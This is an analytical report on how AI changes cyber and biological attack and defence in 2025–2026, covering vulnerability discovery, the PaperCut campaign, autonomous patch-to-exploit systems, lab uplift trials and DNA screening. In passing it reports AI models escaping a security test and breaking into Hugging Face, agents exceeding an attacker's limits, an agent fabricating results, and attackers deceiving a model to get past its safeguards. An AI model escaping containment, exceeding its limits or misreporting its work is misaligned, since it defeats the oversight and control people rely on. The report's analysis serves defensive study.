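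AI has sped up some of the defenders' steps much more than others. Models find flaws very quickly and can draft patches, but checking the patches and getting people to install them is still slow. A British government survey cited in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Two weeks used to be a fairly short delay, but when the makers of the print-management software PaperCut disclosed two flaws in August 2026, security researchers used AI to produce working attacks within a day (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*).

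Disclosure is getting faster too, partly because the rules are changing. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, even if there is no patch. It will cut this to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). The deadline gives slow companies a reason to hurry, but if they miss it, attackers learn the details before a patch is available.

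### What defenders have gained

In August 2025 DARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse. By DARPA's account, the seven finalists found 54 of the planted flaws, more than three-quarters of the total, and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. Each task cost about $152 on average, far less than an expert would charge for days of work.

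Anthropic started a much larger effort, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to its Mythos model so that they could search important software for flaws before attackers had anything as good. By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. Greig (2026), in *Google*, gives an official American count of about 67,000 new flaws of all kinds published in 2026 by late September, so many of the flaws Glasswing found must be missing from the public catalogue.

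Patching lags far behind discovery. Anthropic wrote in May that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch what AI found. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), published in November by the security company VulnCheck, was more critical. Of the 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger for open-source software, 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes.

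Part of the problem is that someone has to check every report, and many open-source projects rely on a few people, often volunteers. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of devices, judged that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe real vulnerabilities. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already complained, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic wouldn't release enough detail for outsiders to judge its figures.

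VulnCheck's count probably makes the project look worse than it is. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that outsiders can measure only the open-source part. When Microsoft or Cisco finds a flaw in its own software and quietly patches it, the fix doesn't appear in the ledger. This is a good reason to think there have been more than 217 fixes, but it doesn't show how many more.

A flaw that someone has found but not yet patched is no more dangerous than before unless the details leak or attackers find it too. But attackers are getting similar tools, and many of these flaws seem worth attacking. Markovic (2026) reports in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that about half of the flaws AI discovers would let an attacker run programs on somebody else's machine.

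Software makers have been issuing patches at record rates since the summer. Google's researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Most of these flaws were presumably there all along, so the increase doesn't mean that software is getting worse. But each disclosure creates work, and the number of people who install patches hasn't doubled along with the number of disclosures.

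#### Rewriting old programs

Defenders can also remove a whole class of flaws at once. Many serious flaws come from mistakes in how a program handles a computer's memory, and languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Rewriting an old program used to be too expensive for most owners. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how an AI supervised by one engineer took 11 days to rewrite about 535,000 lines of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in Rust.

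There is good evidence that safer programming languages help. *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, 2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of the flaws in Android in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024, after programmers began writing most new code in such languages. But those programmers wrote the new code by hand and mostly left the old code alone. There doesn't yet seem to be a comparable measurement for old programs that AI has translated. A translation could remove the memory errors but introduce other mistakes, such as letting the wrong people log in.

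AI also produces a lot of code that nobody has checked properly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) warns that people with little or no programming experience now make software with AI, and that some of it ends up inside companies and open-source collections. Flaws in this code could cancel out some of the gains from rewriting.

### What attackers have gained

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Anthropic's coding agent to try to spy on about 30 organisations. The hackers had told the AI that it was doing defensive testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the AI did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. Only a small number of the break-ins succeeded, and the hackers had to check the results by hand because the AI exaggerated and sometimes made things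 up.

Models have improved since then. In March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that, over 18 months, the best public models had gone from almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. None finished, and a full attempt cost about £65. In July the British and American governments' AI testing bodies published results for a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to get through. The strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times out of ten, and an open-weight model succeeded once. The network was weakly defended, and the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't get the same results.

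#### The PaperCut campaign

The attack on PaperCut users shows how far AI-assisted attacks have come outside the laboratory. GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of sensors, followed the campaign and published a timeline. PaperCut announced the flaws on 27 August 2026. On the afternoon of 31 August an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, started with an empty workspace. With AI's help, the attacker studied the announcement and the patch, built a practice network, and broke into an organisation in Australia just under four hours after starting. About two hours later, the attacker had full control of the organisation's network.

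The main campaign began the next morning. Hundreds of AI agents broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September they had got into at least 440 systems belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the systems were in education, probably because schools and universities are PaperCut's typical customers. At one American high school, the attacker went from first entry to full control of the network in seven minutes.

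However, GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control at only 12 organisations, about 3 per cent of those identified. Ordinary precautions partly explain this, and in at least one case a commercial firewall stopped the attack completely. But the attacker didn't immediately follow up at every organisation, so the low figure may partly reflect the attacker's lack of time or interest, rather than how well the victims' remaining defences worked.

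The AI agents also didn't always follow the attacker's instructions. He had listed 28 countries to avoid, including Russia, China and South Africa, but GreyNoise's table shows 20 victims in countries on the list. An attacker who can't keep AI agents within set limits may do more harm than he meant to. Safeguards at the leading American companies didn't prevent the campaign, in which the attacker ran OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

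#### Patches as instructions

A person started the PaperCut campaign and gave it directions. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a system that appears to run without human involvement once started. Its operator had left it on an exposed server. According to Riley, it monitors popular web programs for patches, works out what has changed, and drafts and launches an attack without human approval. The server also held data from victims, many of them apparently French media, entertainment and education websites. Two months earlier, Google had said it hadn't yet seen a fully autonomous attack of this kind on real targets.

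Google's researchers think attackers may find it more efficient to study patches than to search for unknown flaws, because a patch narrows down where to look. This weakens the defenders' main advantage, because a patch that protects the people who install it may endanger everyone else. For example, an AI research agent independently discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software. Greig reports that one group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven days.

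AI helps with unknown flaws too. Google has reported a zero-day attack that it believes somebody developed with AI and planned to use widely. Google's researchers found it first and may have prevented its use.

The October 2026 emergency in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 per cent of websites use, turned out better than many people feared. Researchers using OpenAI and Google models found two critical flaws in the language, and its developers released emergency patches on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, so website operators rushed to install the patches. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. Five days after the patches, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher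 had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed* (2026) found no reports of mass attacks. Defenders can evidently move quickly when a flaw makes the news, but it is less clear that they could do so every week.

AI can cause harm without a human attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. However, Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who had reduced the models' safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

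### Who is ahead?

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks attackers can make better use of AI than defenders can for now. He published his argument in September 2026, and Martin (2026) summarises it in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attack either works or it doesn't, so an AI can try something, see the result and try again. Defenders often get no such feedback. If nobody breaks into a company this month, its defences might be good, or nobody might have tried.

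Defenders also have more to lose from mistakes. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, while a bad patch or firewall rule can shut down the company it was supposed to protect. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which slows defenders down. He suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and judging any automatic action by criteria such as how much it would affect and whether someone can reverse it.

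Chismon's argument seems right about defending live networks but is less convincing about writing software, where a defender can test a patch on a copy before anyone depends on it. DARPA's contest gave the machines a fairly clear test of whether a patch worked, and they did well. The argument therefore suggests that AI will help software makers sooner than the people who keep a hospital's computers running.

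#### Have attacks risen?

If attackers were far ahead, one might expect a wave of attacks by now. Martin noted in September that there had been no rise in cyberattacks comparable to the record rate of patches. A week later Google published figures that count partly against this. From January to August 2026 attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. An even pace in 2025 would have produced about 85 in eight months, so the rate went up by roughly two-thirds. (Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the growth as almost 100 per cent, perhaps because it uses a different comparison.)

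However, disclosures doubled during the same months, and attackers used well under 1 per cent of the flaws disclosed. Google's researchers attribute the rise to faster use of dangerous flaws that are already public, not to a large increase in zero-days. The baseline for zero-days is quite stable. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

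None of these figures measures harm. The PaperCut campaign reached 395 organisations but adds only two flaws to Google's count. A single flaw in a hospital system could do more harm than a hundred in office printers. So it is too early to conclude either that the feared wave of attacks has arrived or that it isn't coming.

#### The organisations that patch last

The main concern of *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is "trailing-edge" organisations, which run old software, have few security staff and install patches late. The British survey found that a third of businesses had a rule to install updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year.

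Their neglect may have made sense until recently, because there were far more vulnerable organisations than skilled criminals, and a good programmer could usually earn a comfortable living legally. Suppose a break-in at a small firm takes $5,000 worth of skilled labour and brings in $1,000 on average. The thief would lose money. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the firm becomes worth attacking, even though nothing about it has changed. These figures are invented, but the NCSC reported a cost of £65 for a full attempt on a simulated company, which suggests that costs could fall that far.

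The PaperCut campaign looks a lot like what the paper predicted in 2025. Someone found it worthwhile to attack hundreds of schools, libraries and charities at once. It is only one campaign, and GreyNoise doesn't know whether the attacker wanted to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access. But someone who wanted to cause destruction wouldn't need to make money from the attack, and could presumably have used the same agents.

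#### Will the flaws run out?

The hopeful case is the later stage of Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, when defenders have found nearly all of a program's flaws. Francis deSouza of Google Cloud expects something similar in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (2026). He predicts that programmers will eventually use AI to find vulnerabilities as they write code, and that the code will be harder to exploit than ever, but he calls the transition "a critical window of risk".

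The flaws left to find don't appear to be about to run out. If the searchers had already found most of them, new searches should keep turning up old ones, but only 1,654 of the 37,966 findings in Glasswing's ledger, or 4.4 per cent, are marked as duplicates. This is weak evidence, because the searches may keep moving on to new programs, and Anthropic may remove many repeats before they reach the ledger.

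In an analysis for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Andrew Lohn expects that whether AI helps attackers or defenders more will vary across the field, because both have so many different goals. AI will make the digital world larger and more complicated, and AI components have weaknesses of their own. Replacing manual controls with automatic ones could also make it harder to keep systems running during an attack. But defenders control the systems being attacked, so they can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way. They could also gain more from AI than attackers do if it reliably does the work that now overwhelms them, though Lohn considers this far from guaranteed.

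So far the evidence fits his view fairly well. Today's AI attackers leave a lot of traces, which makes them easier to detect, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that basic failings still account for most successful intrusions. A company that installs patches within days and watches its network may well be safer in a few years than it is now, but a school with one overworked technician probably won't be unless somebody else installs its patches. Anthropic has released a product that scans code and suggests patches, but it mostly helps people who write software, not those who only use it, like the school.

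### Weaknesses in cryptography

Flaws in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and lets computers verify identities, can be much harder to patch than flaws in a web program. If a widely used method proves weak, thousands of companies may have to replace it in everything from browsers to bank cards, and no patch can protect messages that somebody has already recorded. This is closer to Shevlane and Dafoe's master key example, in which people had to change the locks by hand.

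By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had used AI to find weaknesses in cryptography and had told the US government about them. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026), the New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

The companies responded on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

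If replacing a weak method takes years and exploiting it takes days, a pause helps defenders because every month of secrecy gives them more time to replace it. But the NSA breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so outsiders can't easily tell which job it had in mind.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), by the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser, argues against slowing down. She supports careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, a pause by two American companies would leave the weaknesses in place for whoever finds them next and delay the search for something better.

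Her argument is strongest if others are close behind, and open-weight models trail the leading ones by only months. The NSA's record also supports it. The agency knew about the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for years and kept it secret to exploit it, and Microsoft's customers were still installing the patch when the worm arrived. A short delay in publishing the details could still be worthwhile if people used it to replace the weak methods. But they would first have to be told which methods are weak, and the secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it.

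## What has AI done to attack and defence in biology?

A computer worm and a contagious virus both spread without further help from whoever released them. But a software patch can reach millions of computers overnight, while a vaccine has to reach people one at a time, including people who live far from a clinic or don't trust it.

This is largely why Amodei worries more about biology than about any other field where AI could help a lone attacker. Diseases spread quickly on their own, but governments have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment for many people. Unless the response is "lightning quick", he argues, much of the damage will be done first. He is more hopeful about computer security, where attacks are less likely to kill people and defenders might keep up if they invest enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by a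 large international group of experts, using AI to detect pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs is likely to be a key protection, especially because current safeguards on AI are limited.

The attacker's advantage begins only once a disease is spreading. Before that, his job is harder, because he has to get every step right, from obtaining materials to doing the laboratory work in secret, while defenders may need to block only one. So it matters a lot whether AI makes these early steps easier.

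### Tests of knowledge

Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much AI raises a person's chance of completing a task, compared with using the tools they had before. They have tested for it with written questions, computer work and laboratory work, and found quite different results.

AI does best on written questions. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of expert virologists at working out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that the questions were in the experts' own specialities. Such questions are a better test than questions about textbook facts because they draw on unwritten practical know-how. But explaining a failure that someone has already described clearly is easier than noticing it and putting it right.

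*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a test in which novices tackled eight sets of computer-based biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours, with either AI or only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had attempted four of the sets using the internet, and novices with AI outperformed them on three. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices weren't getting the models' best results.

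A critical blog post, *Novice Uplift?*, points out that novices' accuracy rose only from about 5 to 17 per cent with AI. They were still wrong about five times out of six, so they shouldn't be called competent. But if they also beat experts on three sets out of four, the problems must have been very hard.

### The laboratory trial of 2025

The best public evidence about hands-on work comes from a trial by the research group Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models of the day from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

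The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in summer 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received safety training and a lesson in using AI, but no biology lessons. Three core tasks represented the main stages of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished all three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). Among those with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55 per cent of those without it (p = 0.059). The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and more people with AI than without it completed each of 21 of them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would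 have helped.

Only nine people finished, so the trial could have detected only a very large difference and doesn't rule out that AI helps novices in the laboratory. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect and a doubling, so the trial doesn't clearly contradict the doubling or tripling that Anthropic's own tests suggested in the same period.

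#### Unskilled hands or bad advice?

A novice can fail in the lab because he is clumsy or because the AI gave him bad advice. The distinction matters for forecasting, since better models fix bad advice but do much less for clumsiness. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tried to separate the two causes in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the participants' conversations with the AI and their laboratory notebooks.

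They concentrated on one task that began with a choice of materials, which participants could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, however, many people had requested the right materials along with several wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had started the laboratory work with a plan that could succeed, so the success rate for the hands-on part was perhaps 12 out of 29 (41 per cent) rather than 12 out of 56 (21 per cent).

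Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and they cope better with badly worded questions. Sixty people with AI got as far as requesting materials. If all of them had received good advice and then succeeded 41 per cent of the time, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who avoided the bad advice may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But it suggests that better models alone could come close to doubling the success rate on a task like this. Testing this would require repeating the trial with current models.

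Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that took part in this reanalysis, think people rely too much on attackers' inexperience for protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. Aum Shinrikyo's failure, despite its trained virologist, counts against this argument. So does the trial, in which more than nine out of ten people in both groups failed to finish, even though they had a stocked laboratory and did not have to work in secret. But they had only eight weeks, and a determined group could practise for years.

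Machines may eventually do the practical work too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. AutoDNA weakens the assumption that anyone who wants an experiment done must have the practical skills to do it. But people still had to build the laboratory, prepare the supplies and deal with breakdowns, and the demonstrations didn't involve living cells, so they don't show that a novice could do anything dangerous.

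### Help for people who already have the skill

Most trials study novices because novices are so numerous. AI might matter just as much to trained biologists, who already have the hands-on skill and could use AI to work faster or outside their speciality. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a continuing debate about which group gains more.

Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had blocked five cases in which scientists used its Claude model for worrying research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). This doesn't prove that any of them meant harm, because research on how a disease spreads can look much the same whether the aim is to stop an outbreak or start one, and a company that sees only the conversation may be unable to tell.

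Specialised design tools also mostly benefit people with training. Researchers have used an AI model to design the whole genome of a working virus that infects only bacteria. One survey in the Safety Report found that only 3 per cent of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards.

General-purpose models have more protection. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Amodei writes that the filters account for close to 5 per cent of Anthropic's cost of running some models. When he wrote, nothing required companies to keep the filters, so a company under pressure could drop them to save money. Users can also strip the safeguards from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists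 methods for permanently removing dangerous knowledge from such models among the things researchers still need to work on.

More uplift doesn't lead to a proportional increase in attacks. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what it would mean if a future version of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, which would still be very bad. It makes sense that the likelihood would rise less than novices' success, because an attacker also needs a motive and materials, and some human-caused outbreaks would be laboratory accidents.

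### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists routinely order custom DNA online. This gives defenders a chokepoint, which is something an attacker needs and someone else can withhold. The companies that sell the DNA can check whether an order resembles part of a dangerous organism, and whether the customer is a real laboratory with a reason to want it.

For a long time this protection was mostly theoretical. Amodei cites a test by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in which 36 of 38 companies filled an order containing the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus.

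AI has made screening harder for the companies that do screen. Their software looks for similarity to known threats, but AI design tools can change a protein's sequence while trying to preserve what it does. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening programs missed many harmful proteins that AI had redesigned this way. The team worked only on computers and warned the software's makers before publishing. After repairs, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the designs most likely to work. Disclosure worked well here because the weakness was in software, where Shevlane and Dafoe expect disclosure to help defenders.

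*Innovation Enables Responsibility*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a different approach. Google DeepMind's SynthID Bio puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function, so that a DNA synthesis company could recognise them. The method is a proof of concept, and it wouldn't identify designs from tools that don't add the mark.

#### The law

The United States had no binding federal rule on screening synthetic DNA orders until 5 November 2026, when the White House issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers have to check customers and screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards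 and Technology (NIST) has verified. The software will report suspicious orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding for up to five years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's laboratory. New ones must run only jobs that approved software has authorised, except for limited offline use.

Private companies, individuals and laboratories without federal funding are exempt, and a malicious actor is unlikely to have federal funding. A supplier that sells to both federally funded and private buyers may find it easier to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to pay for screening. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a bill from January 2026 that would have the Commerce Department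 require gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers. A House bill is also pending, but as of mid-November Congress had passed neither.

Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found other gaps, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks some of the wording is too vague to stop a determined attacker. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that older benchtop machines remain in use, that the policy applies only in the United States, and that people can alter organisms without ordering DNA at all. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that NIST will have enough money to do its part.

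The limited reach of American screening rules may matter less than it seems. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign companies may adopt the rules to keep American customers, and notes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand.

#### How many attacks would screening stop?

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets targets for 2030. It aims for more than 80 per cent of companies to screen orders and customers, and for 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. As a rough estimate, if 80 per cent of companies screened and 90 per cent of those passed the test, a company chosen at random would stop a dangerous order 72 per cent of the time, up from 5 per cent.

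However, an attacker who could try a second company would have a 48 per cent chance of getting the order past at least one of them. Reporting an order is therefore as important as refusing it, because a visit from the FBI after the first refusal would prevent the second attempt. It also helps if attackers can't find out which companies are careless, which is another of Monrad and colleagues' targets.

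### Stopping an outbreak

If prevention fails, the outcome depends on how fast the disease spreads and how soon people respond. Suppose an attacker infects ten people, and a vaccine is ready 100 days after someone identifies the disease. The 100-day target comes from the 100 Days Mission of CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months. The table shows how many people would be infected by the day the vaccine is ready.

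| Infections double every | Disease identified on day 50 | Disease identified on day 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | everyone | 168 million |
| 10 days | 328,000 | 41,000 |
| 20 days | 1,800 | 640 |

These figures are only illustrative. They leave out the time it takes to vaccinate people and the precautions frightened people would take, and a slow disease would probably take longer to notice. But the figures show why defences that seem weak separately can be strong together. If the disease killed 1 per cent of the people it infected, the worst case in the right-hand column would mean about 1.7 million deaths and the best about six. In the best case, defenders would have intercepted the attack without catching the attacker, because six deaths would be a terrible crime but not mass harm.

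**Earlier detection.** Health agencies already test sewage for viruses they know about. Sequencing reads the genetic material of everything in a sample, so it could reveal a disease nobody was looking for. This kind of monitoring exists mostly as pilot programmes, and sampling the air is less developed than sampling wastewater. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats Covid-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring, and discusses who should pay for a better system. Detecting an outbreak doesn't stop it, but if infections double every ten days, finding it a month earlier means an eighth as many infections by the time it is found.

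**Cleaner air and protective equipment.** Far-ultraviolet light (far-UVC) kills airborne germs and seems to do little harm to skin and eyes, so the lamps can stay on while people are in the room. Companies already sell them, but few buildings have them, and researchers are still studying their long-term safety and the ozone they produce. Good respirators are the defence closest to use, but it is hard to have enough of them, in the right sizes, for the people who keep hospitals, water and electricity running.

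Neither lamps nor respirators would have to work perfectly to slow or end an outbreak. If infections double every five days, and people pass the disease on about five days after catching it, each person infects two others. Cutting transmission by 29 per cent would stretch the doubling time to ten days, and cutting it by more than half would end the outbreak. If each person infected ten others, ending the outbreak would require a cut of more than 90 per cent. Any estimate of how much lamps and respirators would cut transmission across a whole city would be a guess.

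**Faster and broader vaccines.** Cara (2026), in *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working*, reports that a coronavirus vaccine designed with AI at the University of Cambridge has passed its first human trial. It appeared to be safe and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses. First human trials don't test whether a vaccine prevents disease, so this one may be years from general use. The researchers hope to make similar vaccines for influenza and Ebola. If people had already received a broad vaccine, they wouldn't face the 100-day wait, but only for the virus families it covers.

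**AI for defenders.** OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces a programme that sponsors vetted developers to use GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research. One of the first, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is building software that screens DNA by what it would do instead of what it resembles, which might catch more of the redesigned proteins. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is working on treatments, and CEPI has access for its vaccine work. OpenAI has published aims and partners but no measured results, so it is too early to say how much the programme helps. Models that speed up vaccine design also can't do much to speed up trials, manufacturing or getting people vaccinated.

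Several imperfect defences can together stop most attacks. Suppose AI safeguards turn away half of all attackers, DNA screening stops 72 per cent of the rest, and people contain the outbreaks from half of the remaining attacks. The share that succeeds is then 0.5 × 0.28 × 0.5, or 7 per cent. The earlier table required an interception rate of 90 per cent for a million capable people and 99 per cent for ten million, so 93 per cent would be enough for a million but not for ten million. Two of the three figures in this calculation are invented. It also assumes that the defences fail independently, but a skilled attacker who gets past one is more likely to get past the next.

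Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation because they are useful whether a pandemic is natural or deliberate. This is an advantage over most defences against terrorism. A city that cleaned the air in its buildings would have fewer cases of flu every winter, even if nobody attacked it.

### Mirror bacteria

Nearly all life uses molecules of the same handedness. A bacterium built from their mirror images might escape the immune systems and enzymes that keep ordinary bacteria in check, and in the worst case crowd out other life. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned that someone could plausibly create one within "the next one to few decades", and called for a halt to work towards it. Some of them had been trying to build such organisms and stopped. Their restraint offers good protection while only a few specialists could do the work. But Amodei fears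 that an AI far more capable than today's could work out how to do it much sooner and help someone who hadn't agreed to stop.

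## Can defences be spread before the dangerous capabilities are?

Most of the defences against hacking and disease already exist in some form, but few people have them. Schools run software that has needed a patch for months, and hardly any offices have lamps that kill airborne germs. If these defences reached everyone before AI that could help with serious attacks did, people could perhaps keep powerful tools without having to trust each other, and without anyone having to reform malicious actors or even identify them.

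### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, made the best-known case for this strategy in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was partly responding to "effective accelerationists", who want to speed up technology in general. Buterin agrees with them that delaying technology does harm. Better food, sanitation and medicine have lengthened lives so much that even the world wars look like brief dips on a chart of life expectancy. But he doesn't expect the pursuit of profit to lead to the safest technologies, so he wants people to favour those that help defenders more than attackers. He calls this d/acc, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential.

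He would speed up four kinds of defence:

- Physical defence: equipment that keeps people supplied and connected when trade or infrastructure breaks down, such as satellite internet. Buterin expects broken supply chains to cause most of the deaths in a nuclear war.
- Biological defence: air filtering, far-ultraviolet light, cheap tests, and vaccines that people can make locally. He wants the whole process, from the start of an outbreak to vaccines being available worldwide, to take no more than a month.
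- Cyber defence: secure chips, programs that run in isolation from the rest of a computer, and cryptography that lets someone prove one fact, such as citizenship, without revealing anything else.
- Information defence: tools that help people spot falsehoods and scams. His favourite is Community Notes on the social network X, which displays corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve of.

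Buterin wants these defences to work without a central authority, partly because such an authority can itself be dangerous. In the sequel, *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he says that government-funded research may have caused the Covid-19 pandemic, a claim scientists still dispute, and that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. Centrally run defences also protect people only while decent people run them. And he thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. Switzerland can leave a lot of power to its cantons partly because mountains protect it, whereas people who are easy to attack tend to end up ruled by whoever is strongest.

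He illustrates the idea with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Pocket air testers receive an update that lets them recognise the new virus, and about 60 per cent of people wear a mask when theirs beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Heavy air filtering has already cut transmission, so this ends the outbreak within two months without any government having to force people to comply. The story is fairly plausible, since it needs most people to take modest precautions rather than everyone to obey. But it begins with the filters already in place, and somebody has to pay for them years before the outbreak.

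Many technologies can be used for both defence and attack. The satellite internet that kept Ukraine connected after the Russian invasion has also guided Ukrainian attack drones. Buterin accepts that some cases are ambiguous, but thinks the general principle still holds, just as the principle of freedom holds despite arguments about taxes.

Getting people to build the right technologies may be harder. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that d/acc depends on followers who build only technologies that meet its criteria, and on a culture that still approves of doing so after all of today's followers are dead. Incentives shape culture, so if offensive technologies sell better than defensive ones, approval may not be enough.

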